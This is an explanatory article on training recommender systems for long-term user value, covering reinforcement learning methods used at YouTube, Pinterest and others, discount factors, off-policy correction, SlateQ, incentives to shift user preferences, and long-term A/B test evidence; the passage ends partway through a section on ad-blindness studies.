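# Reinforcement learning for long-term user value in recommender systems

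## From predicting clicks to optimising long-term value

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Such systems produce YouTube's home page, Instagram's Explore tab and Pinterest's image grids. For most of their history, engineers trained them to predict an immediate response, such as whether a person would click on an item, like it, or watch it to the end. Since about 2019, several large platforms have also trained them on outcomes hours, days or weeks later, such as whether the person comes back. They have often used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The hope is that these recommenders will serve people better than ones trained to maximise clicks, but there is a worry that a system scored on a person's future behaviour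 can raise its score by changing that person.

### How a recommender picks from millions

Platforms have limited computing power and only a fraction of a second to make recommendations, so they narrow down the items in stages. Without those limits, they could score every item for every user, as Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) points out. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described the classic form, in which one neural network generates candidates and a second ranks them. Instagram Explore now has three stages, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026). Retrieval fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, a light model cuts these to 100, and a heavier model ranks those 100. LinkedIn's feed retrieves 2,000 posts from several million within a few milliseconds, according to *Large Scale Retrieval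 for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*.

Candidate generation is fast because most of the computation happens in advance. In the common "two-tower" design, one network turns the user's history into a vector (a list of numbers) and another turns each item into one. The closer the two vectors, the better the match. Item vectors do not depend on the user, so the platform can compute them beforehand and then search for those nearest the user's vector without checking the whole catalogue.

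The ranker, the model that scores the surviving candidates, can examine user and item together in detail, but it would be too slow for millions of items. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the split: rankers are trained on items that were already relevant enough to reach the user, so their scores are less reliable for other items.

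The ranker predicts how a user will respond to each item. Meta's predictions for Explore include the chance that a user will like, save, reshare or comment on a post, watch more than 95% of a video, give up on it within three seconds, or tap "Not Interested". The platform then has to combine these predictions into one number. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pinterest's ranker multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers tune the weights to business needs, and in doing so they decide, in effect, how many clicks a save is worth.

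Nearly all of these responses come within seconds or minutes, and there are good practical reasons for relying on them. Even immediate feedback is sparse. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, point out that most users have seen only a small fraction of the items and have explicitly rated or otherwise given feedback on even fewer. Return visits are rarer still, and harder to attribute to particular recommendations. Someone who opens the app on Thursday may have scrolled past hundreds of items on Monday, and may have come back because of a notification. Jiang and colleagues give this attribution problem as one reason that many methods stay with clicks and saves. Another is the cost of storing and matching records over days or weeks for millions of users. User interests also drift, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) note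 in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, so a proxy that tracked retention last year may no longer do so.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

A click predictor treats each recommendation separately. The alternative is to treat a user's whole sequence of recommendations as one problem, in which each choice affects what comes after. The standard formalism for this is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

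A music feed, the case that Matveev and colleagues work with, shows the parts:

- The *state* is the listener's history up to now: tracks played, likes, skips, searches.
- The *action* is the track that the feed plays next.
- The *reward* is a number that scores the response. In their version a like earns 1, and the share of the track that the listener heard adds up to 0.1 more.
- The *transition* is the move to the next state. The history grows by one track and one response, and the listener may now be in a different mood.
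- The *policy* is the rule that gives each track a probability of coming next in a given state.

The transition matters most for what follows because it represents any influence that recommendations have on the user. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), the state includes both the user and the user's history, and the transition is the recommendation's effect on both. The contextual bandit, a simpler model, leaves this effect out. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of online advertising, where the context is the page a visitor is reading, the action is the choice of advertisement, and the reward is a click. The model assumes that the advertisement has no effect on which context comes next.

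To compare actions by their consequences, the system needs a total. The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with each further step counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the feed can play an old favourite or a song by a singer the listener has never heard. The listener plays the favourite to the end and likes it, for a reward of 1.1, then finishes two more tracks without liking either, for 0.1 each. If the feed plays the unfamiliar song instead, the listener finishes it without liking it, for 0.1, but it leads to two more songs in the same style, which the listener likes, for 1.1 each. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the favourite has the higher return, 1.1 against 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the favourite's return is 1.1 + 0.09 + 0.081, or about 1.27,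 while the unfamiliar song's is 0.1 + 0.99 + 0.891, or about 1.98. The unfamiliar song has the higher return when γ is above roughly 0.62.

Much of the dispute over long horizons arises because the sum of rewards is the same whether the new song uncovered a taste the listener already had or created one.

### How far ahead is far?

A recommender with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning it learns only from the immediate response. For γ between 0 and 1, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, which measures how far ahead the recommender looks, in steps. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) call this quantity the "effective planning horizon" in *POMRL*.

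| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps |

Murphy interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends after each step. With γ = 0.9, the interaction lasts ten steps on average. Rewards lose weight gradually, though, so one ten steps ahead still counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

We can learn rather little about how long-term a recommender is from its discount factor alone, because the time it covers also depends on how long each step lasts and when the sum of rewards ends. With γ = 0.9, a recommender looks about half an hour ahead if each step is a three-minute song, but ten days ahead if each step is a daily visit. Matveev and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and end the sum when an unbroken run of recommended tracks ends, so even raising γ to 0.99 would not bring anything that happens tomorrow into the return.

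Planning over a longer horizon also does not always produce better long-term results. When a system plans with a model estimated from little data, the model's errors accumulate along the planned path. Khetarpal and colleagues, extending earlier work on this problem, show why a smaller γ can then produce better results, even when those results are measured over the longer horizon.

### Training method and horizon are separate choices

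Reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimise for the long term, although people often use the term as shorthand for that. It adjusts a policy to increase its return, which may cover only one step. Supervised learning trains a model to predict a recorded label for a given user and item, and that label can be a delayed outcome.

Jiang and colleagues gave Pinterest's supervised ranker a fairly long horizon by adding one more prediction, whether a user will save an image and then go back to it. Most of the labels come from same-day returns, but a tap on the saved image up to six days later also counts. They chose this window after looking at how quickly such returns decline. Users tapped again on 4.7% of saved images on the day of saving and 0.3% on the ninth day. In a two-month A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigned 24 million users to two versions of the system, the new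 ranker raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The gain is small, but it required no reinforcement learning or extra computation. A label such as "returned within seven days" would work the same way.

Wang and colleagues, also at Pinterest, instead sum later rewards, crediting a recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, discounted by γ. This sum is a return as defined above, and they designed it to work with both supervised and reinforcement-learning models. A supervised model that predicts it estimates what tended to follow an item under the *old* recommender, while reinforcement learning can also account for what the new policy will do next. To train its language-model-based ranker, described in *GenRec* (2026), Netflix uses separate reward models to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with later outcomes such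 as returning to the service. It then uses those estimates to weight the training examples.

Reinforcement learning without a long horizon is also common. A contextual bandit, for example, has a horizon of one step. Generative recommenders produce item identifiers token by token, as a language model produces text. Matveev and colleagues argue that one of them, OneRec, also lacks a long horizon, because its reinforcement learning aligns the model with a ranker's scores and does not optimise long-term reward. In contrast, the REINFORCE recommender that Chen and colleagues built for YouTube combines reinforcement learning with a return that includes later rewards.

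Some designs fall between optimising each session alone and optimising across sessions. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues, 2021) keeps the learning within single sessions but adds a bonus at the end of each one as a proxy for the effect on later sessions.

So an outsider cannot infer from a platform's use of reinforcement learning how far ahead its recommender optimises. Any argument about the dangers of a long horizon also applies, at least to some degree, to a supervised ranker with a seven-day label, because the label credits any change to a user that makes them more likely to return within the week.

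### Effects, incentives and preferences

Every recommender affects its users, because what people see changes what they know, what they are tired of and sometimes what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that this also holds for myopic systems. An *incentive to influence* users exists only when the training objective rewards changing them, whether or not the system ever learns to do so.

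*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the standard illustration. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A myopic algorithm can hide the incentive to change users, since its training gives no credit for what users do later.

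A recommender can change people's preferences without having an incentive to do so, or have the incentive without producing the change. A myopic recommender might show a viewer crime series night after night because those get the most clicks, and leave the viewer wanting little else, though its training never rewarded that outcome. A long-horizon recommender might have an incentive to change people's preferences but too little data to learn how. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. They think this is often appropriate, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

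People also confuse a change in behaviour with a *preference shift*, which is a change, caused by the recommender's choices, in what a user wants or would choose from the same options. A listener who plays more jazz this month may have come to like it more, or the feed may have offered more jazz, perhaps because it had detected a taste the listener already had.

A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows how easily a change in a recommender's estimate of a user's preferences can be mistaken for a change in the preferences themselves. The platform temporarily boosted certain reminder videos late at night for some users. According to the study, the boost has a lasting effect only if responses to the boosted videos enter the recommender's next update and alter what it shows afterwards. A system that rarely shows a category collects few responses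 to it, so its estimate of the user's interest can stay wrong until something like the boost supplies the missing data. Its recommendations may then change even if the user's preferences have not.

Telling these cases apart is hard because the logs record people's choices from the lists the system offered, not their preferences. To infer preferences, Carroll and colleagues have to assume a formula for how likely a person with given tastes is to pick a given item from a given list, and then work backwards. A click out of curiosity looks the same in the log as a click out of real interest. Ordinary engagement metrics involve no inference about preferences. As Carroll and colleagues note, a system that completely overwrote a person's tastes would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

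Welfare, meaning whether the person is better off, is one step further away. People return to a service because it is good, but also out of habit or because they have no alternative. Jiang and colleagues found that users who went back to saved images sooner were active on more days in the following month, but they caution that the causation may run the other way, with active users coming back sooner. Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences would leave a problem if the recommender has changed them. The person may judge the same feed differently before and after the change, and the data cannot show which judgement should count.

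Researchers take broadly three views of what lengthening the horizon does. Mazoure and colleagues and Wang and colleagues see it as a correction, because clicks are a misleading proxy for lasting value and a recommender that accounts for later consequences has less incentive to maximise clicks. Carroll and colleagues warn that accounting for those consequences rewards the system for shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A third view is that the horizon is not the main cause of preference shifts, because myopic recommenders produce them too.

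## How YouTube trained recommenders on delayed reward

Google researchers published two papers on reinforcement learning at YouTube in 2019. Chen and colleagues trained a candidate generator, one of several systems that nominate videos for the home page and the panel beside a playing video. Ie, Jain and colleagues changed the ranker in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. Both systems learned from rewards that arrived after the first click, but only the ranker experiment compared a longer horizon with a shorter one.

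### From watch history to a probability for every video

The candidate generator condenses a user's history into a vector, the user state s. A recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one step to the next, updates this vector after each video:

sₜ₊₁ = zₜ ⊙ tanh(sₜ) + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W uₜ)

Here uₜ is a vector for the latest video, W is a learned matrix, tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates zₜ and iₜ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current state and the latest video. zₜ sets how much of the old state to keep, and iₜ sets how much of the new video to add. The network also receives the page, the device and the time of day. Videos that earned no reward leave the state unchanged, on the assumption that the user probably never noticed them.

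A softmax function then turns the state into a policy. Each video a has its own vector vₐ, and its probability is

π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ/T) / Σ exp(s·vₐ′/T)

The better a video's vector matches the state, the higher its probability. The temperature T, normally 1, controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The sum in the denominator covers millions of videos, too many to compute each time, so training uses a random sample of them. When serving users, the system searches for the vectors nearest the state, much as a two-tower model does.

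To train this policy, Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that changes the network's parameters in the direction

Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that makes the recommendation at step t more probable, and the return Rₜ sets how far to move. A recommendation followed by a lot of viewing gets a large increase in probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, every increase takes probability away from other videos.

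The immediate reward reflects what the user did with the video, and is zero if the user did not click it. The return adds up discounted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, so a video recommended at noon can get credit for what the user watches that afternoon, and perhaps that evening, but not for a visit the next day.

### Correcting for what earlier recommenders chose

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also produced the data, which was not true at YouTube. Logs arrived in batches several hours apart, and the policy was updated many times between batches. Much of the data also came from other recommenders with very different policies.

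Chen and colleagues show the resulting bias in a simulation with items numbered 1 to 10, where each item's reward equals its number. The behaviour policy favours the worst items, choosing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to each item's reward multiplied by how often the behaviour policy chose it. Items 5 and 6 then have the highest probability, at 13.6% each, while item 10 ties with item 1 at about 4.5% because the behaviour policy rarely showed it. On a real platform, the same bias keeps popular videos popular, since videos that earlier systems showed often have had more chances to collect reward.

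The remedy is to weight each logged recommendation by π(a|s)/β(a|s), an importance weight in which π is the new policy and β is the behaviour policy that produced the logs. If the old policy recommended a video 1% of the time in some state and the new one would recommend it 4% of the time, each logged recommendation of that video in that state gets a weight of four. With these weights, the simulated policy learns to choose item 10 every time, however skewed the logs are.

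YouTube could not look up β because several systems had produced the recommendations. Some were outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in a given state. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated β by adding a second softmax to the same network and training it to predict which videos the logged systems would recommend. This second output learns from every recommended video, including those that nobody clicked, since leaving those out would distort the estimate. It uses the same user state as the main policy, but training it does not change how that state is computed. If one system always picks video A in some state and another always picks video B, the estimate represents them as a single policy that chooses between A and B at random.

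Dividing by a small β can produce very large weights. Suppose the old systems showed a video once in 100,000 times and the new policy would show it once in 100. The weight is 1,000, so a single viewer who stayed all evening could distort the policy. Chen and colleagues cap the weight at e³, or about 20. This makes learning more stable but undercorrects for the videos the old systems showed least.

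Reweighting cannot recover an outcome that nobody observed, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, so it cannot help with videos that the old systems never showed. The recommender therefore has to explore. Picking videos at random would produce inappropriate recommendations, so Chen and colleagues retrieve a pool of the most probable videos, much larger than the page needs. They always include the few most probable and draw the rest at random from the pool, according to their probabilities.

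### Credit for what the old recommenders did next

The weight π/β corrects only for the current recommendation, but the return also depends on later recommendations, which the old policies also chose. An exact correction would multiply the current weight by the corresponding ratio for every later recommendation and adjust for how often each policy brings users into the current state.

Such products can take extreme values. If each ratio is either 2 or ½, the product over 20 recommendations can range from about a millionth to about a million, so a handful of sessions would dominate training. Chen and colleagues keep only the first ratio. This adds some bias but greatly reduces noise, and they cite a proof that the resulting loss is limited by how far the new policy departs from the old one.

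Without the later ratios, each update improves individual recommendations as if the old recommenders would choose everything that follows, so it does not plan a coordinated sequence. Suppose a beginner's chess video leads to hours of happy viewing, but only if an intermediate lesson comes next. If the old recommenders usually followed it with something unrelated, its logged returns will be low. Even if the new policy is likely to recommend the intermediate lesson, the update still credits the beginner's video with what happened under the old policies.

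Repeated training weakens this limit. YouTube trained the model continuously on data less than a day old. Once the new policy has recommended the intermediate lesson often enough, the logs contain its effects, and a later update can give the beginner's video more credit. The model can learn a rewarding sequence over many rounds of training, provided that its parts appear together in the logs.

Chen and colleagues did not study incentives to influence users, so any conclusion about those incentives is inferred from the design. The return counts several hours of later behaviour, so a recommendation that makes someone keener to keep watching that evening raises it. The objective therefore contains such an incentive, as Krueger and colleagues define it. Dropping the later ratios does not remove the incentive, but probably makes some forms of influence harder to learn. An update can still reward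 a video that changes viewers in a way that raises the return under the existing recommenders, but it gives little credit to a change that raises the return only after a series of new follow-up recommendations.

Matveev and colleagues restore some of the later ratios. Their music recommender processes a listener's whole history in one pass, which gives them the old and new policies' probabilities at every step. They multiply the ratio for the current track by the ratios for up to nine later tracks in the same session. They trained the system on a public dataset of five billion user interactions and held out the last week for testing.

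To estimate how the new policy would perform, they used a "doubly robust" method. It combines reweighted rewards from the logs with predictions from a model of listeners' responses, so errors in one can partly offset errors in the other.

| Ratios in the importance weight | Estimated return per session |
|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.613 |
| 1, as at YouTube | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.631 |
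| 15 | 0.630 |

The first ratio accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, and using more than ten brings no further gain. The differences are small, and the estimates are uncertain. A simpler method, reweighting alone, estimates the new policy's return at 1.47, although sessions in the test data averaged only 0.59. Matveev and colleagues ran no A/B test, which they name as the study's main limitation.

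The cap also limits the effect of the longer correction. It holds the whole product to at most 0.5, and the new policy starts as a copy of the old one, so every ratio is 1 at first and every product is already above the cap. The correction therefore has an effect only when the new policy has become less than half as likely as the old one to produce a stretch of tracks. Those stretches then count for less, but stretches that the new policy would choose more often get no extra weight.

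The same study also tests planning at the moment of recommendation. The system generates several possible continuations of eight tracks each, predicts the listener's response to every track, and plays the first track of the most promising continuation. This raised the predicted return of every model tested. When both models planned this way, a supervised model trained only to predict tracks with a positive immediate response slightly overtook the reinforcement-learning model. The result is weak evidence about real listeners because the same response model was used to choose the continuations and to score them. But it does show that a recommender trained only on immediate responses can still take a longer horizon into account by planning when it serves users.

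### Filling a page rather than a single slot

The standard correction has another weakness on a service like YouTube, which shows many videos at once. It trains the policy as if the user will see only one recommendation. The best policy in that case puts all its probability on one video, so training does little to teach the policy which videos should fill the other places.

Chen and colleagues address this by changing what the training optimises. Suppose the system fills a page by drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates. A video with probability π misses a single draw with probability 1−π, and misses all K draws with probability (1−π)ᴷ. Its chance of appearing on the page is therefore

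α = 1 − (1−π)ᴷ

To optimise the page, they replace π with α in the corrected update. The weight α/β then multiplies ∇ log α. Since ∇ log α equals ∇α/α, the two α's cancel and leave ∇α/β. The chain rule gives ∇α = (dα/dπ)∇π, and ∇π is the same as π∇ log π. The result is the standard update, with its weight π/β, multiplied by one extra factor:

dα/dπ = K(1−π)ᴷ⁻¹

This factor measures how much a small increase in a video's probability improves its chance of reaching the page. For K = 16, the value YouTube used, it falls steeply:

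| Probability per draw, π | Chance of appearing on the page, α | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.0005 |

When the policy gives a promising video a 1% probability, the video gets a push almost 14 times as strong as under the standard correction. At 10%, the video appears on four pages out of five, and the push is about three times as strong. Above roughly 17%, the push is weaker than the standard one, and by 50% it is almost zero because the video is almost certain to appear anyway. The policy therefore stops adding probability to its top video, which leaves room for the viewer's other interests.

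A second simulation shows the effect with two places to fill. One item has a reward of 10, another has a reward of 9, and eight others have a reward of 1 each. The standard correction puts almost all the probability on the first item and no longer distinguishes the second from the other eight. With the top-K correction, the second item keeps a substantial share, about 40% by Rawat's reading of the plot.

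The derivation relies on two simplifying assumptions: at most one video on the page earns any reward, and a video's return does not depend on which others appear beside it. Either can fail on a real page. A viewer may open two videos from the same page, and ten near-identical videos are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

### What the candidate generator's live tests measured

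Chen and colleagues tested each change on live YouTube traffic, with total watch time as the main measure.

| Change | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some exploratory data | Training without it | +0.07% watch time |
| Importance weights | No correction for logged data | No significant change in watch time; +0.53% videos viewed |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard importance weights | +0.85% watch time; −0.16% videos viewed |
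| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% watch time |
| Weight cap raised from about 20 to about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% watch time |

The exploration test trained two models on equal amounts of data. Both learned from the 90% of users who received the usual deterministic recommendations. One also learned from another 5% who received deterministic recommendations, and the other from 5% who received partly random ones. A gain of 0.07% from so small a share of exploratory data suggests that wider exploration would bring a larger gain, as Chen and colleagues expected. In an earlier test, serving these partly random recommendations did not significantly change watch time.

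Importance weighting nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the videos that the old model favoured. It is less clear whether users benefited, because neither views nor watch time directly measures satisfaction. Users started more videos but did not spend significantly more time watching, which Chen and colleagues took to suggest that they "are indeed getting more enjoyment". By that measure, though, the top-K correction made things slightly worse, since people then watched for longer but viewed fewer videos.

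The results for different values of K fit the explanation above. With K = 1, which reduces the method to the standard correction, watch time fell by 0.66%. With K = 2 it fell by 0.35%, and K = 32 performed about as well as K = 16. In a follow-up test, K = 8 gave a gain of 0.15% over the production setting. These effects cannot be added together, because the team built each successful change into the system before testing the next change against it.

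In every experiment, the test and control models used the same reward function, with the same return over 4 to 10 hours. They differed in how they handled logged data, the page or exploration. The gains therefore show the value of correcting biases and filling the page better. The experiments did not test whether a longer horizon helped, and the gains might have been just as large if the return had ended at the first click.

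Rawat makes the same criticism and adds that the simulations could not supply the missing evidence. In both simulations, the user has no state for a recommendation to change. No live test varied the discount factor either. The paper's premise is that today's recommendation affects what the user will want later, but its results don't isolate that effect.

The system's place in the pipeline further limits the conclusions, because a separate ranker made the final selection. According to Ie and colleagues, the YouTube ranker they set out to improve scored videos by their immediate expected engagement. If the candidate generator, which was trained on several hours of reward, fed its nominations to such a ranker, as it may have, that would weaken any effect of its longer horizon.

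### SlateQ: estimating the long-term value of a page

Ie and colleagues made the ranker itself account for longer-term reward. Their method, SlateQ, learns a *Q-value* for each possible action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. Value-based methods like SlateQ pick the actions with the highest estimated values, whereas REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. Chen and colleagues had avoided value-based methods because they can be unstable when a neural network estimates the values.

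Learning is difficult because the action is a whole "slate", the set of videos on the page. Even a slate of three videos from 1,000 candidates allows more than 166 million combinations. No platform could show each one often enough to learn its value.

SlateQ avoids this with two assumptions:

- The user chooses one video from the slate, or none.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the chosen video, not on the others that the user saw and passed over.

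The value of a slate A in state s is then an average of the values of its videos, weighted by the probability that the user picks each one:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) Q̄(s, i)

The value of slate A in state s is the sum of P(i|s, A) × Q̄(s, i) over the videos in the slate and the option of picking nothing. P(i|s, A) is the chance that the user picks video i from the slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the expected return once the user has picked it, including whatever happens on later visits. The system therefore has to learn one value per video instead of one per slate, and it already has a model that predicts clicks, which supplies P(i|s, A).

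Ie and colleagues use a small example to show why the best slate does not always consist of the videos with the best individual scores. Video *a* has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8 if chosen. Videos *b₁* and *b₂* each have an appeal of 1 and a long-term value of 1. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The user picks each option with probability proportional to its appeal.

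With *a* and *b₁* on the slate, the user picks *a* half the time and *b₁* a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. With *b₁* and *b₂*, the user picks each a third of the time, for a total of about 0.67. Including *a* lowers the total because the more appealing video draws clicks away from a more valuable one. The top-scores method, which multiplies each video's appeal by its value and picks the highest results, would still put *a* first, with 1.6 against 1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the best slate exactly, but the live system used the simpler top-scores method because it is fast.

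The second assumption leaves out the possibility that seeing a thumbnail without clicking it makes a person curious, annoyed or interested in a new subject. Ie and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the assumption a reasonable simplification when the videos people watch affect them far more than the ones they skip.

Before the live test, the researchers compared long-term and myopic recommenders on simulated users. The simulation has 20 topics, 14 low-quality and 6 high-quality. Users choose items by topic because they can't see quality in advance. High-quality items use up less of a user's limited time, so the session lasts longer. Each item also shifts the user's interest in its topic, usually strengthening an existing like or dislike. A recommender can therefore do well by moving users towards the high-quality topics, even if this reduces immediate engagement somewhat.

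A random recommender averaged a return of 159.2 per session, and a myopic one averaged 166.3. The version of SlateQ later tested live averaged 168.4, and the best version averaged 174.6. The long-term versions also recommended higher-quality items. Treating every slate as a separate action worked much less well. In another comparison, this method took about six times as long to train as SlateQ but averaged 164.2, compared with SlateQ's 170.7.

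These simulated gains bear directly on the dispute over horizons because influence on users is part of the design. Ie and colleagues write that they simplified the simulation to focus on "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests". In the simulation, this influence is good for users because it leads them to better content and their satisfaction depends entirely on quality. But the algorithm is rewarded for engagement. If low-quality topics had kept users in the session longer, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for moving them towards those topics instead. This is an inference from the setup, as Ie and colleagues did not simulate that case. Their results also do not show how much of the gain came from changing users' interests and how much from choosing better items within their existing interests.

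### The live comparison of long-term and myopic ranking

The live experiment ran for three weeks on YouTube's home page. The existing ranker combined several predictions, including one of the immediate engagement with each video. For a small share of users, Ie and colleagues replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement. They kept the other predictions, the inputs and the structure of the neural network the same. The main difference between the two groups was therefore whether later engagement counted, which makes this test much more informative about the time horizon than the tests of the candidate generator.

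YouTube trained the new prediction on pairs of consecutive home-page visits. When a user clicked a video, its training target was the immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the slate on the user's next visit. Because that estimate already included the value of the visit after it, and so on, information about later visits could reach earlier recommendations even though each training example covered only two visits.

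Visits can be minutes or days apart, so the discount depended on elapsed time rather than the number of visits. A reward that arrived after a gap of Δ had the weight γ^(Δ/c), where c sets the time scale. If c were one day and γ were 0.9, engagement a day later would count for 90% as much as immediate engagement, and engagement a week later for about 48%. Ie and colleagues capped each user's sequence at "N days" but do not give the values of N, c or γ.

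As with the candidate generator, this training method, called SARSA, values a video by what tends to follow it under the policy that produced the data. Choosing the videos with the highest estimates improves on that policy by one step each round, so coordinated sequences can develop only as new recommendations produce new data. Ie and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version that estimates the value of the best possible future slates, but they did not test it live.

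Users with the long-term ranker consistently engaged more than those with the myopic one, and the difference was statistically significant. The daily increases ranged from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. More of the engagement also came from videos near the top of the page, where the new ranker had placed those with the highest combined scores. Even a small gain is notable because the control was a heavily optimised production system.

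The experiment is good evidence that counting later engagement can increase total engagement, but it does not show why. The new ranker may have served users' existing tastes better or shifted them, and Ie and colleagues report only engagement, which could rise in either case. They regard engagement as reflecting "some form of user satisfaction", but the experiment did not test that.

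## The case for long horizons: what clicks miss

Platform researchers argue that counting later visits brings a recommender's objective closer to what users value. A click reflects what someone expected from a title and a thumbnail. Only the person's later behavior, whether they stay, come back or give up on the service, shows if the item met that expectation. A recommender trained on clicks alone scores well by showing items that look better than they are, because its training ignores how disappointed users behave afterwards.

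### Where bait stops paying

Suppose a platform can fill a slot with either of two items. Users click the good item with probability 0.5. They click the bait item with probability 0.6, but each showing of it drives the user away for good with probability 0.05. After n showings, the good item has earned 0.5n clicks on average. The bait item earns 0.6 clicks at the first showing and 0.6 × 0.95 at the second, because 5% of users have left by then. Its total is

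0.6 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 12 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Showings | Clicks on the good item | Clicks on the bait item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 7.70 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 11.93 |

Bait earns more total clicks than the alternative over eight or fewer showings, but not over nine or more. A platform that shows a user only bait averages at most 12 clicks from that user, however long it waits.

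Discounting gives a similar answer. With no cut-off, the good item's return is 0.5/(1−γ) and the bait item's is 0.6/(1−0.95γ). The two are equal at γ = 0.8, which is an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of five showings, so the good item has the higher return at any longer horizon.

The length of the horizon also matters. If the sum of clicks ends after a fixed number of showings and the recommender can switch between items, the best plan is to show the good item until four showings remain and then switch to bait. At that point, an extra 0.1 of a click outweighs a 5% chance of losing fewer than two clicks. Similarly, a return that ends after a few hours, like that of YouTube's candidate generator, does not include the loss when a user fails to come back the next day.

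The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. If each showing of bait drove away only one user in 1,000, γ would have to exceed about 0.995 before the good item won, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 200 showings. So the case for long horizons depends on how much damage poor recommendations do and how quickly they do it.

### What happened when platforms waited

Few companies have run experiments long enough to measure what clicks miss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from a workshop of 26 specialists and from published tests. In one of those tests, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms that targeted clickbait and "ads farms" made the most difference. After a month, the users in this group were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions,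 but after two years they were less active than other users.

YouTube ran roughly the opposite test, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their queries, which a naive engagement metric would count as a gain. But they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

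These cases fit the bait example well but are unusual. Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published work overstates the problem because reversals are more interesting. At Netflix, a review of 200 A/B tests found that in 95% of cases, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

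That finding supports click-trained recommenders less than it may seem to. It mostly concerns a single metric tracked over time, so it suggests that early return visits predict later ones, but doesn't show whether clicks predict them. Participants also named changes to content quality among the exceptions, as the bait argument predicts. There is also little evidence about harmful changes, because teams tend to end an experiment early when its effects are obviously bad.

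### Learning to ignore advertisements

The most careful measurements of this kind come from advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether Google Search users become less inclined to click ads ("ads blindness") or more inclined ("ads sightedness"). If one group sees more ads than another for three months, its clicks will differ partly because the page is different and partly because the people have changed, and an A/B test alone cannot separate the two effects.

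They solved this by adding a period at the end of the test in which both groups see the same thing. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people learned earlier. To track the change as it happened, they also ran a second experiment that gave the new treatment to a new random set of browsers each day. These browsers had almost always received the old treatment before. Comparing them with browsers that had received the new treatment all along isolates the effect of past exposure, because both sets get the same treatment that day.

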